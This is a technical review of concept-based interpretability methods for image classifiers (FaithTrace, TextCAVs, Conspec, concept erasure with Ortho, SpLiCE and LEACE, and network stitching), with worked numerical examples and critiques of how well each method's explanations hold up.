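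This matters for one of the paper's examples, in which a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat", while the other two methods returned "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior". Most of the heron training pictures show wetlands, so the classifier may well rely on them to recognize the class, but that doesn't establish that the background caused this mistake. Putting the jay on a different background, such as a lawn, would test this. If the classifier still labelled it a heron and "wetland habitat" still came first, the phrase would describe the class rather than the error.

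### Insertion and deletion curves

The directional score covers only very small changes. To measure larger ones, Yamauchi and colleagues move the features a finite distance α along v̂ and in the opposite direction. The distances range from 1% to 32% of the length of the feature vector. They replace the logit with a confidence q that takes the other classes into account:

q(z) = σ( logit_c(z) − highest logit of any other class )

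where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The two changes are then

insertion(α) = q(z + αv̂) − q(z)

deletion(α) = q(z) − q(z − αv̂)

Insertion and deletion should both be positive for a good explanation. In the example, suppose there is one other class, with weights (2, 1). The logits are 11 and 10, so q is σ(1) = 0.73. Moving the features by 0.2 along (0.8, −0.6) takes them to (3.16, 3.88), which shrinks the gap between the logits to 0.72 and lowers q to 0.67. Moving them the other way widens the gap to 1.28 and raises q to 0.78. Insertion is therefore about −0.06 and deletion about −0.05, so the phrase is a poor explanation by this test too.

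These curves are a slightly more independent test than the directional score, because a phrase can raise the predicted class's logit while raising another class's logit even more, and FaithTrace doesn't check for that when it selects phrases. It still had the highest values for every classifier. The table shows the changes for two of the classifiers, summed over six distances and averaged over the top three phrases.

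| Classifier and measure | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, insertion | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-50, deletion | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.048 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, insertion | −0.073 | −0.083 | −0.074 | 0.110 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, deletion | 0.132 | 0.129 | 0.130 | 0.397 |

The insertion results are more convincing than the deletion results. With a linear head, the predicted class's lead is one linear function of the features minus the highest of several others. Moving the features one way along any direction therefore lowers the lead at least as much as moving them the opposite way raises it, and often both moves lower it. This is why even random phrases have positive deletion values for the DINO transformer. FaithTrace is the only method in the table whose phrases clearly raise confidence in both networks when the features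 move towards them.

The effects for ResNet-50 are very small. An insertion total of 0.032 over six distances averages about half a percentage point of confidence per distance. This is partly because confidence can hardly rise when it's already close to 1. On 100 misclassified pictures, where the classifier was presumably less certain, the total was 0.138. It would also help to divide the directional score by the length of the class's own weight vector, which is the steepest possible direction, to show what fraction of the maximum a phrase reaches.

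Insertion and deletion can also apply to whole concepts. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, break a classifier's features down into 25 concepts per class, such as "pointy ears", which a language model suggests. To locate each concept, they draw a small red circle at one position after another in the picture and have CLIP compare each version with the phrase. The similarities form a matrix S, with a row for each position and a column for each concept. If A holds the classifier's features at the same positions, they look for a matrix B without negative entries that minimises

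½ ‖A − S Bᵀ‖²

Each column of B is then a direction in the classifier's feature space that already has a name. On 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34, these concepts scored 0.973 for insertion and 0.902 for deletion. FACE, which finds unnamed concepts, scored 0.952 and 0.939. When Akash and colleagues learned S from the features instead of taking it from CLIP, the deletion score dropped to 0.507, which they interpret as evidence that the language matters.

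The drop shows that CLIP's maps lead to useful directions, but not that the names are right. If someone swapped the labels "whiskers" and "green eyes" after the fit, both scores would stay the same, because they depend only on the directions. The method also reports each concept's contribution as its share of the reconstructed features, not of the logit. A concept that the encoder represents strongly but the head ignores could therefore rank high, as "cushions" did.

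### Planted biases and other independent checks

Every quantitative test of FaithTrace uses the same aligner that selected its phrases. If the aligner's W maps "wetland" to the direction that represents blue feathers, FaithTrace will choose "wetland" for the heron, and the phrase will score well on both the directional score and the curves. Scoring the phrases with a second aligner, fitted to different images or to a different CLIP model, would reveal some of these errors.

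Yamauchi and colleagues checked the directions themselves by moving a photograph's features a long way along v̂ and using MACO to generate an image with the resulting features. The direction for "vibrant blue plumage" produced blue, feather-like structures, and the one for "perched on rock" produced rocky textures. MACO generated these images from the classifier's features without using CLIP, so they are evidence that these directions represent what the phrases describe. However, the check covers only a few examples, which the researchers judged by eye.

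They did not test FaithTrace on a classifier with a known bias. Nicolson and colleagues ran such a test on TextCAVs, using chest X-rays. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise several conditions, including atelectasis (a collapsed lung). They trained a second one after removing every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so that every remaining patient with atelectasis had a device. The second network learned to use devices as a shortcut. Its AUROC for atelectasis was 0.81 on test data with the same bias but only 0.68 on ordinary test data.

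The researchers then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by their score for atelectasis. In the biased network, 44 of the top 50 sentences mentioned support devices, compared with 13 in the ordinary network. Only two of the biased network's top 50 related to atelectasis, compared with 28 of the ordinary network's. This is stronger evidence than any of the scores above, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance and had confirmed it without using text. The result also tests the whole chain at once, because sentences about support devices would probably not have ranked so high if the map had sent them in the wrong direction.

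The 13 sentences from the ordinary network might reflect a real correlation in hospital data, since patients with a collapsed lung may often have tubes, or they might be errors introduced by the map. Nicolson and colleagues say they can't tell which.

TextCAVs was also entered in a contest to find faults that the organisers had planted in ImageNet classifiers. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), the method ranked concepts by how much more sensitive the tampered network was to them than the original network. Nicolson and colleagues report that it came third and that they used it to identify all four of the contest's secret faults. The ranking required a clean copy of the network for comparison, which someone investigating an unknown bias would not normally have.

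## Checking and explaining a classifier with concept logic

TextCAVs and FaithTrace rank phrases, and a person then judges whether the top ones make sense. An engineer may prefer to state a requirement in advance and check it automatically. For example, features that a classifier labels "truck" should resemble "wheels" more than "ears". Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues introduced Conspec, a language for such requirements, in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*.

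### Requirements in Conspec

Conspec has two basic building blocks. One compares a picture's scores for two concepts, and the other names the class that the classifier predicts. Users combine them with "not", "and" and "or". The truck requirement is

predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears

A concept's score is the cosine similarity between the mapped features and its concept vector, as in Moayeri and colleagues' method. Comparing two scores avoids having to choose a threshold above which a picture counts as having wheels. For requirements that depend on whether a picture has a concept, Mangal and colleagues count it as having the concept if it scores higher for that concept than for every other concept on a list, usually of irrelevant ones. A user can then also write the requirement in the other direction: a picture that has wheels and metal but no ears must be classified as a car or a truck.

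A requirement holds over a region if it is true of every input there. To prove the truck requirement, one searches the region for a counterexample, an input that the classifier labels "truck" even though it scores at least as high for "ears" as for "wheels". If none exists, the requirement holds throughout the region, including for inputs that nobody has photographed.

### Reducing the check to linear constraints

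Searching over pixels would mean reasoning about the whole vision model. But the classification head and the aligner both take the feature vector z as their only input, so Mangal and colleagues search over feature vectors instead. In the notation used earlier, with u for the mapped features and concept vectors t of length one, a counterexample must satisfy

low_i ≤ z_i ≤ high_i for every feature i

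w_truck · z + b_truck ≥ w_k · z + b_k for every other class k

u = Wᵀz + b

(u · t_ears) / ‖u‖ > (u · t_wheels) / ‖u‖

The first line limits the search to a box, the second makes the head predict "truck", the third is the aligner, and the last breaks the requirement. Cosine similarity isn't linear, because ‖u‖ depends on z, but ‖u‖ is the same on both sides of the last line and cancels. All the constraints are then linear, and an off-the-shelf solver handles each requirement within seconds. A head with nonlinear layers would need a more powerful solver.

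Mangal and colleagues also ask how badly a requirement can fail. They look for the largest ε that satisfies

u · t_ears > ε + u · t_wheels

For example, suppose a model has two features, the aligner leaves them unchanged, "wheels" is at (0.8, 0.6), "ears" is at (1, 0), and the head predicts "truck" whenever the first feature is at least as large as the second. Two photographs of trucks have the features (4, 2) and (1, 1). Both meet the requirement: before dividing by length, "wheels" scores 4.4 and "ears" 4 in the first photograph, and 1.4 and 1 in the second. The smallest box around them lets the first feature range from 1 to 4 and the second from 1 to 2, so it also contains (4, 1). The head still predicts "truck" at that point, but "ears" scores 4 and "wheels" only 3.8. The requirement therefore fails in this box, with a largest violation of 0.2, even though both photographs satisfy it.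 If the first feature could only go up to 2, the solver would find no counterexample and the requirement would be proved.

### The ResNet-18 study

Mangal and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-18 with a final layer fine-tuned on RIVAL10, the ten-class dataset with attribute labels. The classifier was 96.73% accurate, and zero-shot CLIP was 98.79% accurate. They fitted the aligner on RIVAL10's training pictures and got an R² of 0.786 on the test pictures. This is a good fit, although pictures from ten classes are probably easier to fit than pictures from all of ImageNet.

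The requirements came from the attribute labels. A concept counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training pictures had it. Trucks had six relevant concepts and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 comparisons such as "wheels above wings". The ten classes together had 522 comparisons.

Before proving anything, the researchers measured how often each comparison held on test pictures of the relevant class. For trucks, they describe the rates as consistently high except in comparisons involving "text", and they report similar results for the other classes. The "text" comparisons also had low rates with CLIP's own image embeddings, so the aligner is unlikely to be the main cause. The rates may be low because lettering usually fills only a small part of a truck, and because some of the captions used to build the concept vector, such as "a photo of a text object", are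 phrases that hardly anyone would write.

Results described as "consistently high" can still have many exceptions. For the formal checks, the researchers kept only comparisons that held on more than 95% of training pictures. When they checked CLIP itself, this left 37 of the original 72 comparisons for trucks. At most 12 of the 35 dropped comparisons could have involved "text".

Recognising the class may be enough to satisfy these comparisons, as with the AUROC scores on RIVAL10, because CLIP's average truck embedding is presumably closer to "wheels" than to "wings".

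### The plane that ResNet-18 called a ship

CLIP's zero-shot classifier correctly labels one RIVAL10 picture as a plane, but ResNet-18 labels it as a ship. When Mangal and colleagues mapped ResNet-18's features for this picture into CLIP space and applied the same zero-shot classifier, the result was "ship". In a second example, CLIP correctly labels a picture of a ship, ResNet-18 labels it as a frog, and the mapped features are also classified as "frog".

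Mangal and colleagues present these pictures as evidence that the alignment isn't exact. If it were, the mapped features would equal CLIP's own embedding and would be classified as "plane". This failure is useful to someone investigating why ResNet-18 called the plane a ship, because they need a translation that preserves the mistake, and in these two cases the aligner did preserve it. Two selected pictures can't show how often this happens, but one could count how many of ResNet-18's roughly 160 errors on the 5,000 or so test pictures the aligner preserves.

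### What the solver proved

Nobody knows how to describe the set of realistic pictures mathematically, so Mangal and colleagues tried three kinds of box in feature space. The largest kind covered the range of each feature over all pictures that ResNet-18 assigned to a class, such as trucks. The next largest used only the correctly classified pictures. For the smallest kind, they grouped pictures with similar patterns of active neurons and drew a box around each group, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

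The proofs succeeded only in small regions. Different small boxes satisfied different requirements, but only two boxes for trucks and one for cars had no violations, and each of these contained a single input. In the larger boxes, "rectangular above patterned" had the smallest violation for trucks, while "wheels above coloured eyes" had a large one. With CLIP itself as the classifier, the solver found a counterexample to every requirement the researchers tried.

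Many of these counterexamples may be unrealistic, as (4, 1) was in the example. A box around a class's pictures includes every combination of extreme feature values, which gives it 2⁵¹² corners when there are 512 features. Mangal and colleagues say that noise in the region often caused the violations.

They take the smaller violations in the box for correctly classified pictures as a sign that the classifier meets more requirements when it is right. But that box lies inside the larger one, so its largest violation couldn't be greater. A box around a random selection of the same number of pictures would be a fairer comparison. ε is also hard to interpret because, with ‖u‖ cancelled, it grows with the length of the embedding. In the check of CLIP, it rose from about 0.3 in the smallest region to about 6 in the largest, although two cosine similarities can never differ by more than 2.

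Even a successful proof depends on the aligner. It shows that, within the box, features labelled "truck" map closer to CLIP's vector for "wheels" than to its vector for "ears". If the aligner maps some other property to "wheels", the proof is still valid but is about that other property. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to this definition of the concepts. The proof also doesn't cover a photograph with even one feature outside the box. They suggest checking requirements on individual pictures while the classifier is in use, which would avoid having to define a region.

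The requirement also doesn't show why the classifier predicted "truck". A classifier that recognised trucks by their metal surfaces would satisfy it, as long as metal and wheels occurred together.

### Sufficient and contrastive sets

To find out which concepts a prediction depends on, one can remove them from the features and run the head again. A team that includes three of Conspec's creators does this in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, May 2026). For each picture, they look for two kinds of concept set:

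- A sufficient set preserves the prediction as long as its concepts stay in place, whatever happens to the others. They call this an abductive explanation.
- A contrastive set changes the prediction when all its concepts are removed and the others stay.

Both kinds of set must be minimal, meaning that no concept can be left out. A picture can have many such sets. Suppose "harbour" adds 3 points to the score for "ship", "sea" adds 2 and "sail" adds 2, and the total must exceed 2.5 for "ship" to win. "Harbour" is sufficient alone, and so are "sea" and "sail" together. Changing the prediction requires removing "harbour" and either "sea" or "sail". Removing one concept at a time would not reveal these sets, because no single removal changes the prediction.

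The procedure maps the features into CLIP space, erases concepts there, maps the result back with a second learned map, and applies the original head. The concept lists have 150 to 300 words. With 300 words, a strict check that "harbour" is sufficient would have to try all 2²⁹⁹ combinations of the other 299.

Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that if the prediction stays the same with some concepts erased, restoring one of them never changes it. They then need only one check, with every concept except "harbour" erased. The assumption fails if some concept counts towards another class. Suppose "harbour" alone gives "ship" 3 points, which is enough to win, and "wings" subtracts 1. Restoring "wings" lowers the total to 2, and "ship" loses.

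The researchers tested the assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time, to the 50 sufficient sets that applied to the most pictures. The prediction stayed the same in 99.1% of checks for lakes that the convolutional network VGG-19 had mistaken for pasture, 72.2% for cars that ResNet-18 had classified correctly, and 52.5% for rivers that another ResNet-18 had mistaken for annual crops. They conclude that sufficiency holds for the great majority of nearby combinations, but this overstates the result for the rivers, where nearly half the checks failed. A "sufficient" set is therefore often sufficient only when all the other concepts on the list are removed.

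For contrastive sets, they prove that the simpler check gives the same minimal sets even if the head isn't monotonic, provided every smaller set is checked. Two of their three search algorithms instead shrink a set by trying to drop one concept at a time, which can miss a smaller set when the head isn't monotonic. The sets they report do change the prediction, but some may be larger than necessary.

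### Three ways to erase a concept

The first method, which Canizales and colleagues call Ortho, sets the scores of the erased concepts to zero, keeps the other scores on the list fixed, and otherwise changes the embedding as little as possible:

r = u − C G⁺ (Cᵀu − s)

The columns of C are the concept vectors, G is CᵀC, G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and s lists the desired scores. Suppose "sea" has the vector (1, 0), "harbour" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and a picture's embedding is (3, 4). The picture then scores 3 for "sea" and 4.8 for "harbour". Removing the "sea" direction gives (0, 4), which halves the "harbour" score to 2.4. Ortho gives (0, 8), which keeps the "harbour" score at 4.8.

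To do so, Ortho doubles the second coordinate, which also strengthens any concept that depends on this coordinate but isn't on the list. Even for "harbour", only the dot product is unchanged, at 4.8. Its cosine similarity has fallen from 0.96 to 0.6 because the embedding is now longer. Under the researchers' own definition, erasure must leave the cosine similarities of the other concepts unchanged, though they note that real procedures may disturb them.

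Ortho also leaves everything outside the listed concepts unchanged. With 300 concepts in a 512-dimensional CLIP space, at least 212 dimensions remain even after it erases the whole list. A sufficient set such as "taxi" is therefore sufficient only together with those remaining dimensions, which the listed concepts don't describe.

The second method uses a sparse decomposition. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, proposed rewriting a CLIP image embedding as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings. Their list has 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, all common in the captions of a large web dataset. The weights can't be negative, because it isn't clear what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean. Ideally, one would look for the fewest words whose sum points in nearly the same direction as the picture's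 embedding. That search is very slow, so SpLiCE uses a substitute, which *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) writes as

minimise ‖u − Cw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty sets small weights to exactly zero. If the concept vectors were at right angles, two concepts with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would get weights of 0.7 and 0 at λ = 0.4. Bhalla and colleagues recommend settings that leave about 10 to 30 words per picture. To erase "sea", one sets its weight to zero and adds up the rest.

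This works best if CLIP is linear, so that a picture containing two things has an embedding close to a weighted sum of their separate embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank one. The best weights were close to a half each, but for ImageNet pictures the weighted sum had an average cosine similarity of only 0.76 to the combined picture's embedding. SpLiCE's full decompositions also weren't very similar to CLIP's own embeddings, though they classified pictures almost as accurately. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SpLiCE keeps the information about a picture's meaning and loses the other information in the embedding.

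The part of an embedding that SpLiCE's decomposition leaves out can matter to another classifier. Canizales and colleagues dropped SpLiCE for VGG-19 because replacing the embedding with its decomposition often changed the prediction before they had erased any concept. For the other networks, they excluded the images where this happened.

The third method, LEACE, by Belrose and colleagues, changes the embeddings as little as possible while removing all their covariance with a yes-or-no label for the concept. Pictures with and without the sea then have the same average embedding, and no linear classifier can tell the two groups apart better than a constant guess, at least on the data used for fitting. *LEACE* (2023) also describes a version for pictures whose label is known, which subtracts the part of the embedding that a regression on the label predicts. Unlike the other two methods, LEACE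 needs labelled pictures. It also needs a new calculation for every combination of concepts, and it found almost no sufficient sets within the ten-hour limit.

### Results on RIVAL10 and EuroSAT

Canizales and colleagues explained zero-shot CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 classifiers. Besides RIVAL10, they used EuroSAT, which contains satellite pictures of ten types of land. They grouped pictures by outcome, such as "cars classified correctly", and counted how many pictures in the group each set explained.

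Some of the results are sensible. "Reptile" was sufficient for 94% of the frogs that CLIP classified correctly, and "taxi" was sufficient for 86% of ResNet-18's cars. "Flight" with a negative sign was sufficient for 88% of the cars, meaning that the prediction did not change as long as the features stayed unlike "flight". Erasing "civic" (presumably the Honda) with LEACE changed the prediction for 75% of the trucks that ResNet-18 had misclassified.

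Other results are strange. "Plate" was sufficient for 99% of the annual crops that ResNet-18 recognised, and "modest", "memorial", "jacket" and "ghost" were each sufficient for at least 86% of those that VGG-19 recognised. "Fairy" was among the top explanations for annual crops with CLIP.

The results also depend heavily on the erasure method. The table shows the contrastive set that applied to the largest share of correctly classified pictures. A minus sign marks a concept that the features did not resemble.

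| Classifier and class | Ortho | SpLiCE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, deer | wildlife, hunting, rack, forest (24%) | goat (41%) | hunting (58%) |
| CLIP, frog | six concepts (10%) | reptile (99%) | insect, −monarch (78%) |
| ResNet-18, car | six concepts (19%) | civic (47%) | wheel, −barrier (89%) |
| ResNet-18, annual crop | brown (100%) | plate (96%) | plate (96%) |
| VGG-19, cat | milk (16%) | not used | −agricultural (35%) |
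| VGG-19, annual crop | modest (90%) | not used | beach (92%) |

Erasing the single concept "civic" with LEACE changed 88% of ResNet-18's car predictions. With Ortho, the most widely shared set had six concepts and applied to only 19% of car predictions. Both methods used the same classifier and features, so the difference comes from what each method removes along with the concept.

The annual crop results are also suspicious because, with Ortho, erasing "brown", "box", "tennis" or "board" alone changed the prediction for every picture. If almost any removal can change a prediction, we learn little about the concept removed. Erasing random directions of similar size would show how fragile the prediction is.

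Canizales and colleagues argue that the explanations are sound because the most common ones usually stayed the same when a group of pictures was split in two, and because ten or fewer explanations covered most groups completely. This shows that the method is consistent, but an aligner that always mapped fields near "plate" would also produce the same explanation in both halves. Some groups are also tiny. The reported shares for deer that VGG-19 mistook for cars are all multiples of 20%, which suggests about five pictures. The shares also leave out pictures whose prediction did not change even when every concept on the list was removed.

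They also had the language model Gemini 3 Pro judge which concepts were relevant. CLIP had the highest share of plausible explanations and VGG-19 the lowest. They suspect that the maps may be responsible for VGG-19's low share, since its 4,096 features have to pass through a 512-dimensional space.

One of their interpretations goes too far. For planes, they found the set "flight" and "−nest" with VGG-19, and they suggest that such sets show that the classifier separates different meanings of a word. VGG-19 never receives words, so any ambiguity in "flight" comes from CLIP's text encoder.

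### Does erasing one concept disturb others?

Canizales and colleagues checked their maps with concept activation vectors, which don't involve CLIP's text encoder. They scored pictures for "wings" and "horns" before mapping, after a round trip through CLIP space, and after erasing each concept in that space. The two names are probably switched, because the caption describes the pictures as showing wings but no horns, while the scores suggest the reverse.

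| Score for "horns" | CLIP | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| After the round trip | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| After erasing "wings" | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| After erasing "horns" | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Erasing "wings" hardly affected the "horns" score, as desired. The round trip did more damage, especially to VGG-19. But erasing "horns" lowered the "horns" score by only about 36% from its round-trip value, so by this measure most of the concept remained. In ResNet-18, erasing "wings" lowered the "wings" score from 0.18 to −0.27, a larger change than erasing "horns" made, although the pictures apparently had no wings.

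The researchers report that all the checks held. But the erasure check required only that the score fall, and for the other checks they give the observed changes instead of a limit fixed in advance. One of those changes was 65%. Wings and horns are also easier to separate than "sea" and "ocean". In addition, the erasure check removed one concept at a time, whereas testing a sufficient set erases nearly the whole list.

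Correlation between a concept and a class causes a deeper problem. Suppose a dataset has 100 ships, 80 of them at sea, and 100 cars, 10 of them by the sea. A classifier has a single feature, which is 1 for ships and 0 for cars, and it doesn't represent the sea. The feature still averages 0.89 for pictures with the sea (80 of 90) and 0.18 for those without (20 of 110). LEACE must make these averages equal, which it can do only by setting the feature to the same value for every picture. The classifier then can't tell ships from cars, so "sea" appears necessary for recognising one of them.

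*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves a general version of this conflict. If a concept and a class are correlated, any erasure that hides the concept from linear classifiers both across the whole dataset and within each class must also remove all linear information about the class. LEACE hides the concept across the whole dataset, so it must either destroy that information or leave the concept readable within classes. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, the concept stayed readable within classes after LEACE for all four encoders, and the researchers could predict from the original embeddings roughly how much the erasure would reduce accuracy.

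Their alternative removes only the differences within each class. The ship example has none, because every ship has the value 1 with or without the sea. The method would therefore leave the feature unchanged, and "sea" would correctly turn out not to matter. On chest X-rays, where chest tubes are strongly associated with the diagnosis, it recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost. They designed it to protect patients' privacy, but it would also suit the search for contrastive sets.

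Canizales and colleagues ran one test that doesn't depend on any of these erasure methods. They used an image generator to remove the concepts in a contrastive set from the picture itself, for example the sea and the freight around a ship. The classifier's prediction should have changed if it relied on these concepts, but it stayed the same for 96% of the edited pictures.

The edited pictures' embeddings still had positive scores for the removed concepts. The researchers conclude that vision encoders may infer concepts from context, so that a ship on dry land still suggests the sea. Alternatively, the direction labelled "sea" may partly represent ships. In either case, if erasing that direction changes the prediction, this doesn't show that the classifier relies on visible water. Editing the sea out of pictures without ships would help separate the two explanations. If the "sea" score dropped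 sharply in those pictures but barely changed in pictures with a ship, the ship would be keeping it high.

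## When a well-fitted map reports concepts the model lacks

A direction labelled "sea" may partly represent ships because the two usually appear together. The aligner can also confuse concepts that appear together, because least squares uses any feature that helps predict CLIP's embedding. A feature for one thing can therefore predict another that often accompanies it, and the translation may report a concept for which the model has no feature, even though the fit looks good.

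### Water and boats

Here is a constructed example with invented numbers. A vision model has a single feature, z, which is 1 if a picture shows water and 0 if it doesn't. CLIP space also has a single coordinate, which is 1 if the picture shows a boat and 0 if it doesn't. Half the pictures used to fit the aligner show water. Boats appear in 90% of those and in 10% of the rest. Least squares then gives

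h(z) = 0.1 + 0.8z

Half of the pictures show a boat, so CLIP's coordinate has a variance of 0.25. The predictions are 0.9 and 0.1 equally often, so their variance is 0.16. R² is therefore 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, similar to many of the values Moayeri and colleagues found for real encoders.

| Picture | Model's feature (water) | CLIP's score for "boat" | Translated score for "boat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on a lake | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
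| Empty lake | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Boat on a trailer | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Empty road | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The empty lake gets a high score for "boat" and the boat on the trailer gets a low one. An AUROC test on the original collection wouldn't reveal the problem. A random picture with a boat scores higher than a random picture without one 81% of the time and ties 18% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.90 if ties count as half. Held-out pictures from the same collection give the same results because they contain the same correlation between boats and water. But on test pictures where boats are equally common with and without water, R² is −0.64, which is worse than predicting the average every time, and the AUROC is 0.5.

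The score of 0.9 is the best available estimate of CLIP's coordinate for a picture known only to show water. It is misleading if read as evidence that the vision model detected a boat.

The estimate also depends on the pictures used for fitting. If the pictures came from an inland boat dealer, with boats in 10% of those that show water and in 90% of the rest, the map would be h(z) = 0.9 − 0.8z. R² would again be 0.64, but the empty lake would score 0.1 and the empty road 0.9, although the vision model is the same. Moayeri and colleagues' test with random subsets of ImageNet's classes would probably miss this problem, because most subsets would still include some kind of boat, usually on water.

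Real encoders have far more features. If the model also had a perfect feature for boats, least squares would use it and give water a weight of zero. If the boat feature were noisy, the regression would combine it with the water feature, and the empty lake would get an intermediate score. The noisy case is probably more common in practice, and it is harder to notice.

### Rare concepts and the average R²

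A high overall R² can also hide the complete loss of a concept. Suppose CLIP space had 512 uncorrelated coordinates, each standing for one concept. Of these, 511 concepts appear in half the pictures, and handwriting appears in 1%. The common concepts each have a variance of 0.25, and handwriting has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. An aligner that predicts the 511 perfectly and returns the average for handwriting has

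R² = 1 − 0.0099 / (511 × 0.25 + 0.0099) = 0.9999

Giving every coordinate equal weight helps only a little, since the 512 separate R² values still average 0.998 even though the translated features contain no information about handwriting.

One can instead calculate R² for each phrase by comparing the translated score with the score from CLIP's own image embedding on held-out pictures. Handwriting would then have an R² of 0. But "boat" in the earlier example would still have an R² of 0.64, so this check detects lost concepts but not those the aligner has filled in from a correlation.

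### The problem with exact alignment

Since the aligner's training minimises the distance to CLIP's embeddings, a perfect match seems the natural goal. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* gives it as the ideal: for every picture x,

h(f(x)) = E_image(x)

But then the translated score for any phrase t would be

cos(h(f(x)), t) = cos(E_image(x), t)

The right-hand side doesn't involve the vision model, so two classifiers that both satisfied the first equation would get identical descriptions for every picture, even if they assigned different labels. Running CLIP alone would produce the same descriptions, which therefore wouldn't show where either classifier differs from CLIP.

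Exact alignment would still be an important finding about the encoder, because it would prove that an affine map can recover everything in CLIP's image embedding from the model's features. But the features might not be recoverable from the embedding. An aligner from ResNet-50's 2,048 features to 512 dimensions sends at least 1,536 independent directions to zero, so a concept that the model represents only along those directions would never appear in a description.

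The differences between the mapped features and CLIP's embedding may therefore be the most useful part of the result for someone studying the vision model. The plane that ResNet-18 labelled a ship was informative because the translation disagreed with CLIP. In the boat example, the translated score for the empty lake is 0.9 and CLIP's own score is 0, so the translated features don't distinguish this lake from one with a boat. With a real encoder, you would still have to check whether the model lacks the information or the aligner failed to extract it.

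### Stitching together networks that share no information

Researchers who stitch networks together have faced the similar question of whether two networks represent the same things if one can use the other's features. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, using small networks and handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned to name the digit while the colour varied at random, and another learned to name the colour of patches with no digit. The researchers joined the lower part of the colour network to the upper part of the digit network with a linear layer, which they trained on pictures in which each digit always had the same background colour.

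The digit network alone classified 97.8% of these pictures correctly. The hybrid, joined before the first block, classified 99.9% correctly, which would normally count as a successful stitch.

Information about shape might have leaked through the colour network, since the pictures contained digits. For a stricter test, Smith and colleagues used a second network trained on greyscale digits, and trained and tested the joining layer on plain colour patches. For example, the hybrid had to label red patches "0" and green patches "1". It was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on ordinary digits. No patch contained a digit, so the two parts can't have shared information about digits.

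They then tried larger networks (ResNet-50) and more realistic data. In one case they replaced the first network with "clustered noise", a random vector for each class plus small random variations. Stylised ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with misleading textures, which force a network to rely more on shape.

| What enters the joining layer | Second network | Joined before block 3 | Joined before the last layer | Accuracy to match |
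|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet features, 10 classes | Birdsong classifier | 25.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered noise, 1,000 classes | ImageNet classifier | 96.6% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet features | Stylised ImageNet classifier | 61.5% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylised ImageNet features | ImageNet classifier | 17.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

Smith and colleagues think that stitching works when the first network's features form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters are based on. When they made the noise clusters wider, accuracy fell, from 99.7% to 96.0% in one network. They also joined a digit classifier to itself and trained the connecting layer to call every 7 an 8. When joined at the later layers, this network worked about as well as the original classifier.

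The last-layer results are the least surprising. A linear joining layer followed by a linear head is a linear classifier, so success there mainly shows that a linear boundary can separate the classes. The result for noise at the third block is stronger evidence, because those features had to pass through several frozen nonlinear layers.

The aligner is more constrained than these joining layers, which Smith and colleagues trained on labels they could pair with the inputs as they liked. The aligner's target is CLIP's embedding of the same picture, so it can map red to "zero" only if the red pictures used for fitting usually show zeros. That condition held in the first experiment, where each digit had its own colour. An aligner fitted to those pictures could predict much of what CLIP encodes about the digits from the features of a network that had learned only about colour. The experiments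 show that a successful fit on correlated data is weak evidence of shared content, but they don't show that aligners are unreliable in general.

### Least squares passes a test that label training fails

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) gives direct evidence that the training objective matters. Balogh and Jelasity trained ten copies each of a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and compared the networks block by block. Under a sensible measure of similarity, each block should be most similar to itself and should match the corresponding block in a copy trained from different starting weights. The table shows how often this happened for joining layers trained on labels and for least squares.

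| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Different copies, ResNet | Different copies, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training on labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Accuracy after least squares | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Distance after least squares | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |

When the joining layer was trained on labels, a block often seemed more similar to some other block than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity found that the layer was producing features unlike any the second network normally receives, but that still led to the right label. A detector could often separate these features from normal ones almost perfectly. When the layer was fitted by least squares instead and accuracy was high, its features looked normal.

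This supports using least squares for the aligner, but the test within one network is easy to pass because the identity map fits a block to itself with no error. Between copies of the transformer, the accuracy-based version of least squares was barely better than guessing among the 12 blocks, which would be right about 8% of the time. Normal-looking features don't rule out false concepts either. In the boat example, the empty lake gets the same score as a lake with a boat, 0.9, so a detector of abnormal features would not flag it.

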